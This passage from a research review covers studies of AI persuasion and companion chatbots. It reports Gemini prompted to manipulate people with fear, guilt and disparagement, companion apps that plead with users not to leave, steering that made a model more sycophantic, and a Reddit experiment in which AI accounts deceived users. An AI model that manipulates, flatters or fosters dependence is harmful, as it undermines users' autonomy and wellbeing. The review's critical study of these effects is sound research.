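Rating a screenshot differs from deleting an app you have grown fond of. But if real users behave similarly, companies will have a reason to drop the begging and keep the hook, which was the most effective tactic.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Keeping someone in a chat is a fairly minor effect. Akbulut and colleagues tested for more serious ones, namely whether a model could change what people believe and what they do with money. Their nine studies, published in March 2026, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

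Participants first rated their views from 0 to 100, for example on how strongly they supported letting the police use live facial recognition. A third of them then read a set of cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one version, Gemini was given only that goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the other, it was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

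Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it had crossed the midpoint in the direction of the argument, and as strengthened if someone who already leaned that way had moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They then asked participants to act. People could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also use part of a small bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in the strategy they had chosen, or pay for a trial of the supplement.

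| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped belief, investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped belief, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Put up money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Put up money, investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Put up money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic. For flipped beliefs about investment, 327 people changed sides and 175 didn't after talking to the Gemini that used tactics, compared with 153 and 282 after reading the cards:

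$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{327/175}{153/282}\approx 3.4.$$

That doesn't mean 3.4 times as many people changed their minds. The share rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double.

Gemini had its largest effects on investment. On policy, it changed beliefs and got more people to sign petitions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, the version without tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Participants found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The cards were also more persuasive on health, where they were written as reviews from a focus group, while the investment cards summarised analysts' opinions. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore come from the control condition rather than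 Gemini.

Indian participants also differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for instance, they were more willing to act or commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pooled all participants, including those who had only read the cards. They show that the groups differ in how readily they change their minds or spend a bonus, but not whether Gemini manipulates one group more successfully than another.

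### Why more manipulation didn't mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. They measured propensity in the policy conversations by using another language model to detect eight tactics. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. Despite this gap, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

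The tactics did seem to have an effect on health, where 55% of people flipped with them and 41% without. But even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics, because only one of the two versions was instructed not to deceive.

The mismatch may arise because a total count combines tactics that work with tactics that backfire. In the corrected version of the paper, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini urged if it had appealed to fear or guilt, the most plainly emotional tactics. They were more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

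These correlations don't establish that frightening people is ineffective. Gemini may have used fear mainly when people were already resisting, so fear would be correlated with failure without causing it, much as strong painkillers are correlated with severe pain. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. Their definition of an appeal to fear covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so it excludes fair warnings.

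The counts of manipulative tactics are uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary raters only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones. Such errors weaken any correlation between tactics and outcomes. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the share of replies containing a tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. A company that tested only with simulated users could therefore badly misjudge how often real people will encounter these tactics.

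De Freitas and colleagues avoided the problem of resistant users by randomly assigning individual tactics in Jessie's goodbyes. Again, how common a tactic was did not match how well it worked. "You're leaving already?" was the most common kind of manipulative reply in the audit but one of the two weakest in the experiment, while the hook was less than half as common and kept people more than twice as long.

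### Facts and feelings

Gemini could be persuasive without many manipulative tactics because it could give people arguments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. In the preprint, models and prompts that put more information into a conversation tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, though the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra piece of information was associated with another 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added comparatively little. Akbulut and colleagues mention an earlier study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles did clearly better, so the effect of personalisation may depend on how it is done.

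Emotional wording hasn't been especially persuasive in this research. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which emotionally framed messages from models seemed less persuasive than logical ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that purely emotional replies in online debates persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 57% for replies that combined emotion with logic and credibility. The debaters chose their own approach, so the better ones may simply have used all three. Models may also get less practice at emotional appeals, since *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that they mostly rely on logic and evidence, whereas people lean more on emotion and social pressure.

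Factual persuasion can still be harmful. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments in Hackenburg's experiments tended to be the least accurate. A model that overwhelms someone with false statistics is also manipulating them, even if it doesn't appeal to their feelings.

Emotion probably influences some opinions and actions more than others. A frightening story may not do much to change someone's view of farm subsidies, because she can weigh evidence. Someone who has just said goodbye to Jessie has no evidence to weigh and can easily stay another minute. The early experiments are consistent with this, since sympathy made people play a game longer but did not make them exercise more.

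### What researchers can't ethically test

All of these chatbot experiments prompted or scripted the manipulation. They show what a model can do when someone wants it to manipulate, so they are more useful for judging what a dishonest company could do than how an ordinary assistant behaves. In the simulated policy conversations, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in only 1.9% of replies when instructed to help the user decide.

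The stakes were also tiny. Akbulut's investors risked an extra pound or dollar in a fund that didn't exist, and people may guard their savings much more carefully than a bonus. On the other hand, a participant who feels fine while doing a paid task may be harder to manipulate than the same person in the middle of a divorce. These results don't show which difference matters more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for longer studies in real settings and more participants from outside Western countries.

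Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they kept the stakes low by using small sums of money and invented supplements. They also misled participants about both, and had to correct this afterwards with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. They didn't test companionship, romance or mental health, where emotional pressure could be most dangerous, but name these as subjects for later work.

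To get more realistic evidence, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, without telling the users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

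The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* explains that the advice wasn't binding. The committee later gave the project's leader a formal warning, though it assessed the risks as minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided to publish nothing beyond a preliminary write-up, so the experiment added very little to the public knowledge for which they had deceived people.

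A less objectionable way to study real users would be to remove a tactic already in use. A company whose companion app answers goodbyes with "I need you" could switch to a plain goodbye for a random half of the users who agree to take part, then compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and how often they come back. Meyer's argument is strongest here, because nobody would get anything worse than what the app was already giving everyone. However, only the company could run the experiment, and it would have to be willing to find out how much of the time users spend on its app results from these pleas.

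## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

People can't get bored with Jessie, or start to miss her, in fifteen minutes. To find out which happens over time, researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot most days for weeks. Kirk and colleagues, whose survey showed how many UK adults already turn to AI for company, ran the trial that controlled the chatbot's warmth most precisely.

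### A dial for warmth

Users can undo instructions that tell a chatbot to be friendlier. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation ("act more like a tool"), models running on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. In a trial that relied on such instructions, participants could have changed their assigned condition by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

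Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model from the inside. A language model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through its layers one after another. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and the researchers added it to the activations at one of the middle layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ sets the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. A positive dose makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative one makes it more distant.

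To find the vector, they had three language models write thousands of conversations with paired replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They trained $v$ so that adding it made the friendly reply more likely and the distant one less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. In an invented example, a user writes that her job interview went badly. At one extreme, the steered model might say it had been rooting for her all morning, and at the other, that interview outcomes vary and it could suggest practice questions. The vector's effect persisted when the model was asked to change its style. In a preliminary study of 297 people, adding more of the vector made the text seem friendlier without making it noticeably less coherent.

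However, the vector changes relationship-seeking behaviour as a whole, including humour and claims of lived experience, so it doesn't isolate simulated emotion. It also made the model more sycophantic, with scores on a sycophancy test rising from 37% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = 1.5$, a slightly wider range of $\lambda$ than the trial used. People with the friendlier versions probably heard more agreement as well as more affection, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

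The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The 2,028 UK adults in the survey had signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each group, the trial randomised the dose, the topic (emotional subjects such as health and relationships, or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. People were not randomly assigned to a month of conversations or a single session, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker.

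The trial ran in spring 2025 and used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. Researchers can add a vector only to a model whose internals they can access, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. Today's models are much more capable, so their effects may differ in size.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a man can keep reaching for his phone long after he has stopped enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was what they call separation distress, which is how strongly people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

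In the first session, people rated the friendly versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19, so over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth the gap closed by

$$19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) \approx 6.8$$

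points. People didn't find the friendly versions any more helpful at any stage. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when friendliness is at its most appealing. Ratings from a fourth week would give them less reason to add it.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and slightly faster at higher doses. People who had used the friendly versions also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future nearly 6 points higher. They felt 10 points more understood than people who had used the distant versions, but that feeling weakened from week to week.

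The evidence that liking fell is stronger than the evidence that wanting rose. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something they don't depend on. The researchers also scheduled the sessions and paid for them, so participants couldn't show wanting by opening the app unprompted.

They did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but about 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. People with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, as people did with Laura and Jessie. With the coldest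 version, 16% felt worse about the AI after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% with the other versions, perhaps because it gave a formulaic reply after a month of conversations.

Averages could hide a minority in trouble, so Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. For 14% only liking rose, and for 23% wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency formation. They then calculated how many people would have to use a friendly version instead of a distant one for one more person to show this pattern:

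$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with friendly} - \text{risk with distant}} = 23.$$

That is an increase of about 4 percentage points. The number was lower, at 11, for a friendly version that discussed emotions compared with a distant one that discussed politics, which corresponds to about 9 points.

The classification uses only the direction of each change, so it groups someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point with someone who can't stop thinking about the chatbot. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative, because the same crude rule applied to both.

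### The dose that attached people most

Pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose, and the vector let Kirk and colleagues do the same for friendliness. A straight line fitted badly, so they used a curve:

$$f(\lambda) = b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3.$$

For ratings of how engaging the AI was, and for most signs of attachment, $b_1$ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. With invented values of 8, −3 and −5, for example, the score is 6 points lower than the default model's at the coldest dose, about 4 lower at −0.5, and 2.6 higher at 0.5. At the full dose, the two negative terms cancel the gain, so the score is the same as the default model's.

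The real results had much the same shape, with the highest scores at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Similarly, a chatbot that gushes or talks about its childhood may remind people that it isn't human. The position of the peak is approximate because there were only five doses, and the curve estimates the values between them. The true maximum could be at 0.4 or 0.7.

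Even so, a regulator who wanted to limit attachment and looked only for the most effusive chatbots would miss the ones that people got most attached to. The 6-point difference in separation distress averages the moderate and extreme doses, so it probably understates the effect of the moderate dose.

Commercial models seem to be moving up towards that dose. Replies from the typical model released in 2025 scored about the same as those from the steered Llama at $\lambda = 0.28$. The scores compare the texts, not people's reactions to them. But a company that adjusted its chatbot's tone to maximise engagement would have an incentive to go further in the same direction and stop before users found it creepy.

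### A month later, no healthier

Attachment to something that is good for people needn't be a problem, so Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the friendly and distant versions (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05), and social health differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

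The friendly versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the distant versions did. This benefit also shrank over the month.

Everyone in these comparisons talked to an AI, so the results show no discernible benefit from extra warmth but don't show whether chatbots themselves help. The only participants who didn't have a month of conversations were in the single-session group, which was not randomly assigned. Compared with that group, participants who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health, but those who discussed their own lives did not. Consistent with this, people randomly assigned to emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to political ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on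 something better.

The difference is very small. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked politics would be in better emotional health about 51.7% of the time. It may also be that people who have spent a month discussing their problems remember more of them when they fill in a questionnaire. Still, the result is a problem for anyone selling daily emotional check-ins with a general-purpose chatbot.

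### What people came to believe

The argument that simulated emotion deceives users depends on them forming false beliefs, and the trial provides some of the best evidence on whether they do. After a month, people who had used the friendly versions rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. Their answers were about 5 points higher on whether AI really is conscious, has emotions or feels pain when insulted, though most still thought it wasn't conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later.

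The vector changed how the model talked but gave users no new evidence about whether machines feel anything. People who happened to get a friendlier version changed their beliefs about AI in general because of its tone, though nobody can say for certain that the new beliefs were further from the truth.

Belief that AI is really conscious also rose roughly in line with the dose, while attachment peaked in the middle. The most effusive version put people off but still left them more inclined to think that AI has feelings.

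### Relief that lasts an evening

Many people open a companion app because they feel lonely at that moment, and talking to a chatbot can help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 on a 100-point scale during a session. In a separate single-session experiment, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as talking to a human stranger. Watching YouTube had no significant effect, and people who sat and did nothing felt lonelier afterwards.

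Another of their experiments comes closer than most to isolating the effect of simulated empathy, because it gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. A formal assistant that would discuss anything reduced it by 2.1, and a program that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units had no significant effect. People felt far more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the formal assistant (25). The companion also had a human name, while the other two marked every message as AI-generated, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

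Asking people about loneliness twice, 15 minutes apart, might prompt them to report an improvement. In a further experiment, the researchers asked only afterwards, and users of the companion still reported less loneliness than users of the grammar-and-arithmetic program (26 versus 37).

The relief didn't build up over the week. A control group that only answered the daily questions also became less lonely, and the chatbot group's daily decline was no faster. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes the benefit as acute rather than durable.

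*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) looked for a lasting effect from Replika, a commercial chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships.

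With about 77 people in each group, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{16}{77}} \approx 0.46$$

standard deviations. The relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured after each session was only 0.2, so Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a lasting effect of that size. Their trial does count against any claim that three weeks with Replika transforms an ordinary person's social life, for better or worse.

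There was also little sign of addiction. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey were still using the app at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Wordle is a demanding comparison because millions of people have made a daily habit of it. But six of the 65 Replika users were still chatting, and a study of dependence would need to examine their use.

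The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. However, they asked only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company, so some participants may have been thinking of Replika.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had a larger effect on their relationships, usually a good one. A humanlike chatbot may have more influence, or people who give generous answers to one set of questions may also do so on another. The second explanation fits their scores on the separate social health scale, which showed no such pattern. A few participants also attributed some mind to the word games.

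### Against a stranger

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, some texted Sam, a chatbot whose design drew on research into good relationships, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who had texted a person were less lonely at the end, and texting Sam worked no better than writing the diary.

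Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which further weakens the idea that empathic wording is what lonely people lack. Students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li suggests that what was missing may be the chance to look after someone else. That fits the data, but the trial didn't vary it. A trial could test this by giving some students a chatbot that asks for their help, although a companion app that did this would closely resemble those that plead with users not to leave.

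De Freitas notes in his review that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and that another student may bring access to a wider circle of friends. These are good objections to the claim that human texts are better than a machine's. They matter less to a university deciding what to offer new students, because meeting someone and getting to know their friends is part of what a human partner provides.

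Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* reports that students exchanged only about eight to ten messages a day with either partner, and that the chatbot group also improved somewhat. With roughly 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from Sam. Students are also surrounded by potential friends, and the researchers say a chatbot might be more useful to isolated older people.

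These results are consistent with the finding that chatbots relieve loneliness for an evening. Sam improved students' mood on the day, and Li told 404 Media that people feel better when asked right after talking to a chatbot. The trials that found relief measured how people felt at that moment, while those that found none measured how lonely they had become after two or three weeks. An evening's relief can be worth having even if it has no lasting effect, but not if the person would otherwise have rung a friend.

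### Do heavy users become lonelier?

People often cite a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab as evidence that chatbots make heavy users lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

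People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to spend. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened during the month. If someone's partner left her in the second week, the breakup might well make her lonelier and lead her to talk to ChatGPT for longer.

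Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the trial as a whole. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The randomised comparisons were less alarming. After adjusting for time spent, people in both voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and the expressive voice seemed to do no more harm than the neutral one. But the assigned version affected how much time people spent. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text, so adjusting for time undoes some of the randomisation. Comparing everyone assigned to each version without this adjustment would be easier to interpret.

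This is roughly consistent with Kirk's finding that friendliness increases attachment, because the text version of ChatGPT used more empathic language than the expressive voice. An automated classifier found empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's text messages, 43% of the expressive voice's messages and 29% of the neutral voice's. People who typed also told ChatGPT more about themselves. Text was associated with more dependence than either voice, although typing and talking differ in many other ways.

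### The case for therapy chatbots

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of a chatbot designed as a treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had trained on material based on established psychotherapy, and the others went on a waiting list.

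Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their eating disorder concerns by 19%. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. People tend to answer an advertisement for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better some weeks later anyway. Suppose a typical depression score fell from 20 to 10 with Therabot and from 20 to 16 on the waiting list. The users would have improved by 50%, but only six of the ten points would be due to having Therabot instead of a place on the list.

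Comparing users with a waiting list solves that problem, but it can't show which part of Therabot worked. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, reports that the developers credit content based on proven therapies, access at any hour, and natural, personalised conversation. Therabot's users had all three, along with daily prompts, a sympathetic tone and the knowledge that they were getting treatment. People on the waiting list knew they weren't getting treatment and may have put off looking for help elsewhere.

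Researchers could separate these by giving one group the same exercises in a plain app and another group a friendly chatbot with no training in therapy. They could also test whether warmth adds anything by comparing Therabot with a businesslike version of it, like the businesslike Laura in Bickmore and Picard's exercise study.

For many patients, however, the realistic alternative is a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If most of them will otherwise get no treatment, knowing that Therabot is better than nothing is very useful, even before anyone knows why it is.

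The Therabot result doesn't extend to companion apps. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues' warning that nobody has trained or evaluated these apps to treat clinical symptoms. The team also cautions that, without a clinician's oversight, chatbots like Therabot can be dangerous to someone in crisis. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit is weak evidence about Therabot, because they tested a general-purpose model on the general population.

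### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the trials are arranged by what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

| Trial | Who took part | Compared with | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Adults with clinical symptoms or high risk | A waiting list | Fewer symptoms |
| De Freitas and colleagues | US adults recruited online | Daily questions only | Less loneliness after sessions, with no build-up |
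| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults recruited online | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Li | First-semester students | A diary | Better mood, but no less loneliness |
| Li | First-semester students | Another student | More loneliness than with a human partner |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | A colder version of the same model | More attachment, with no difference in health |

Over several weeks, chatbots reduced loneliness more than no intervention, about as much as a diary or Wordle, and less than contact with another student. Similarly, in a trial described in De Freitas's review, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks became less lonely than students who received no intervention. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its chatbot is better than nothing, even though a phone call would have helped more.

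A trial's results also depend on whom it recruits. Heinz and colleagues recruited adults who had a lot of room to improve. Most people in a cross-section of the public are not severely lonely or depressed, so even a helpful chatbot may not change their average much. Recruitment may also affect how much harm a trial finds. Kirk's participants agreed to a safeguarded study with a button for reporting problems, and Guingrich and Graziano's accepted payment to use an app they hadn't asked for. Someone who pays for a companion chatbot because she has nobody else to talk to could benefit more than they did, or become much more dependent.

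"Dose" also means different things in these studies. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's friendliness and fixed the length of the conversations, whereas the worrying results in Fang's trial concern minutes of use, which people chose themselves. A trial could randomise minutes too, by capping daily use for half of a group of consenting heavy users. If the capped group became less lonely, that would be much better evidence that heavy use causes loneliness.

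Four weeks is a short time in a relationship, so the longer-term effects remain uncertain. If the friendly versions' advantage had kept shrinking at the same rate, people would have found the distant versions just as engaging after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two working weeks, but the trend might equally have levelled off. Sadness at parting is even harder to project to a subscription, which has no planned end date, because much of the sadness appeared only as the end approached.

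## Observing people who use companion systems

Some people have used a companion system for far longer than any of these trials lasted. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and about half had been using the platform for more than a year. Researchers couldn't ethically assign anyone to a relationship like that, and few volunteers would keep it up. To study long and heavy use of real products, researchers have to observe people who chose it themselves.

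Observational studies of companion systems are hard to interpret because people choose for themselves whether to use a companion. If people who talk to one every night are lonelier than others, the companion may have made them lonely, or they may have downloaded it because they were already lonely. Users who answer a second survey may differ from those who drop out. People may also not know how long they chat each day, or may not want to admit it.

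One-time surveys can't separate these explanations, and their results conflict. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than others, especially if they had few human contacts, but that the more dependent users were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who used AI companions for emotional support.

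### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same people twice. They recruited American users of Character.AI through Prolific, an online research panel, and measured interaction intensity, use for companionship, and self-disclosure, meaning how readily people shared personal things. Interaction intensity covered time spent, the number of chatbots a person confided in, and how far chatting had become part of daily life. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

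About 12 months later, 439 people answered again, including 108 who had stopped using the chatbots and whose use the researchers scored as zero. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and they also used it more for companionship and disclosed more, whatever their original reason for using it. Those who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being than their first answers would have predicted.

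The study lost 63% of its participants between its two surveys. Most of them had left Prolific altogether, which is less worrying than if they had found the questions embarrassing. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start than those who didn't, so the study lost many of the heavy users it was well placed to observe. The people who returned had also started with lower well-being. Average agreement with "I feel good most of the time" fell from 4.93 to 4.43 on a seven-point scale, but much of that fall may reflect who returned rather than a decline in people's well-being over the year. Zhang and colleagues corrected their models for the differences they had measured between the two groups, but unmeasured differences could still affect the results.

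### How small the effects are

The researchers proposed that chatbots lower well-being by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. They estimated this with the kind of mediation analysis that De Freitas and colleagues used in the goodbye experiments. At follow-up, someone whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation above average reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

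$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02.$$

They also estimated the indirect effect of heavy use at the start on well-being, through continued use a year later. It lowered well-being by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Based on the spread of people's answers, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, far too little for a user to notice.

| Kind of use at follow-up | Link with time spent with people | Indirect effect on well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
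|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The paper's abstract says that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being, but the estimates in the table don't support that. For each kind of use, lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total link. The remaining link is larger but wasn't statistically significant, which is presumably why the abstract discounts it.

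### Three answers from the same day

A more basic problem is that people reported their current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. A man might be content when he first answers but lose his job six months later. He no longer sees his colleagues, his mood sinks, and he spends his evenings on Character.AI. At follow-up he reports heavy use, little company and low well-being, as the researchers predicted, but the chatbot caused neither his isolation nor his low mood. Adjusting for his initial well-being doesn't help, because he was fine then. The first survey hadn't asked about time with other people, so the researchers also couldn't check whether it had fallen.

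Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating people's use between the surveys as a blend of their first and second answers. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the blend moved towards the first answers. This could be because people use chatbots more when they feel low, or because chatbots lower well-being quickly and the effect then fades. Simulated answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they add no information about what people did during the year.

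A better design would ask the same questions in at least three surveys. Researchers could then check whether a rise in chatbot use came before a fall in time with people, and whether that fall preceded a drop in well-being. A case like the man who lost his job could still mislead them, but they would be more likely to notice such a case.

### Does the loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times over a year to test whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample was 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 answered every survey. Hedrih also reports that, at any one time,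 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the researchers had measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

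In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the broader measure reflects a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatting is unlikely to change. She may be right, but answers to a single question are noisy, and testing two measures gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

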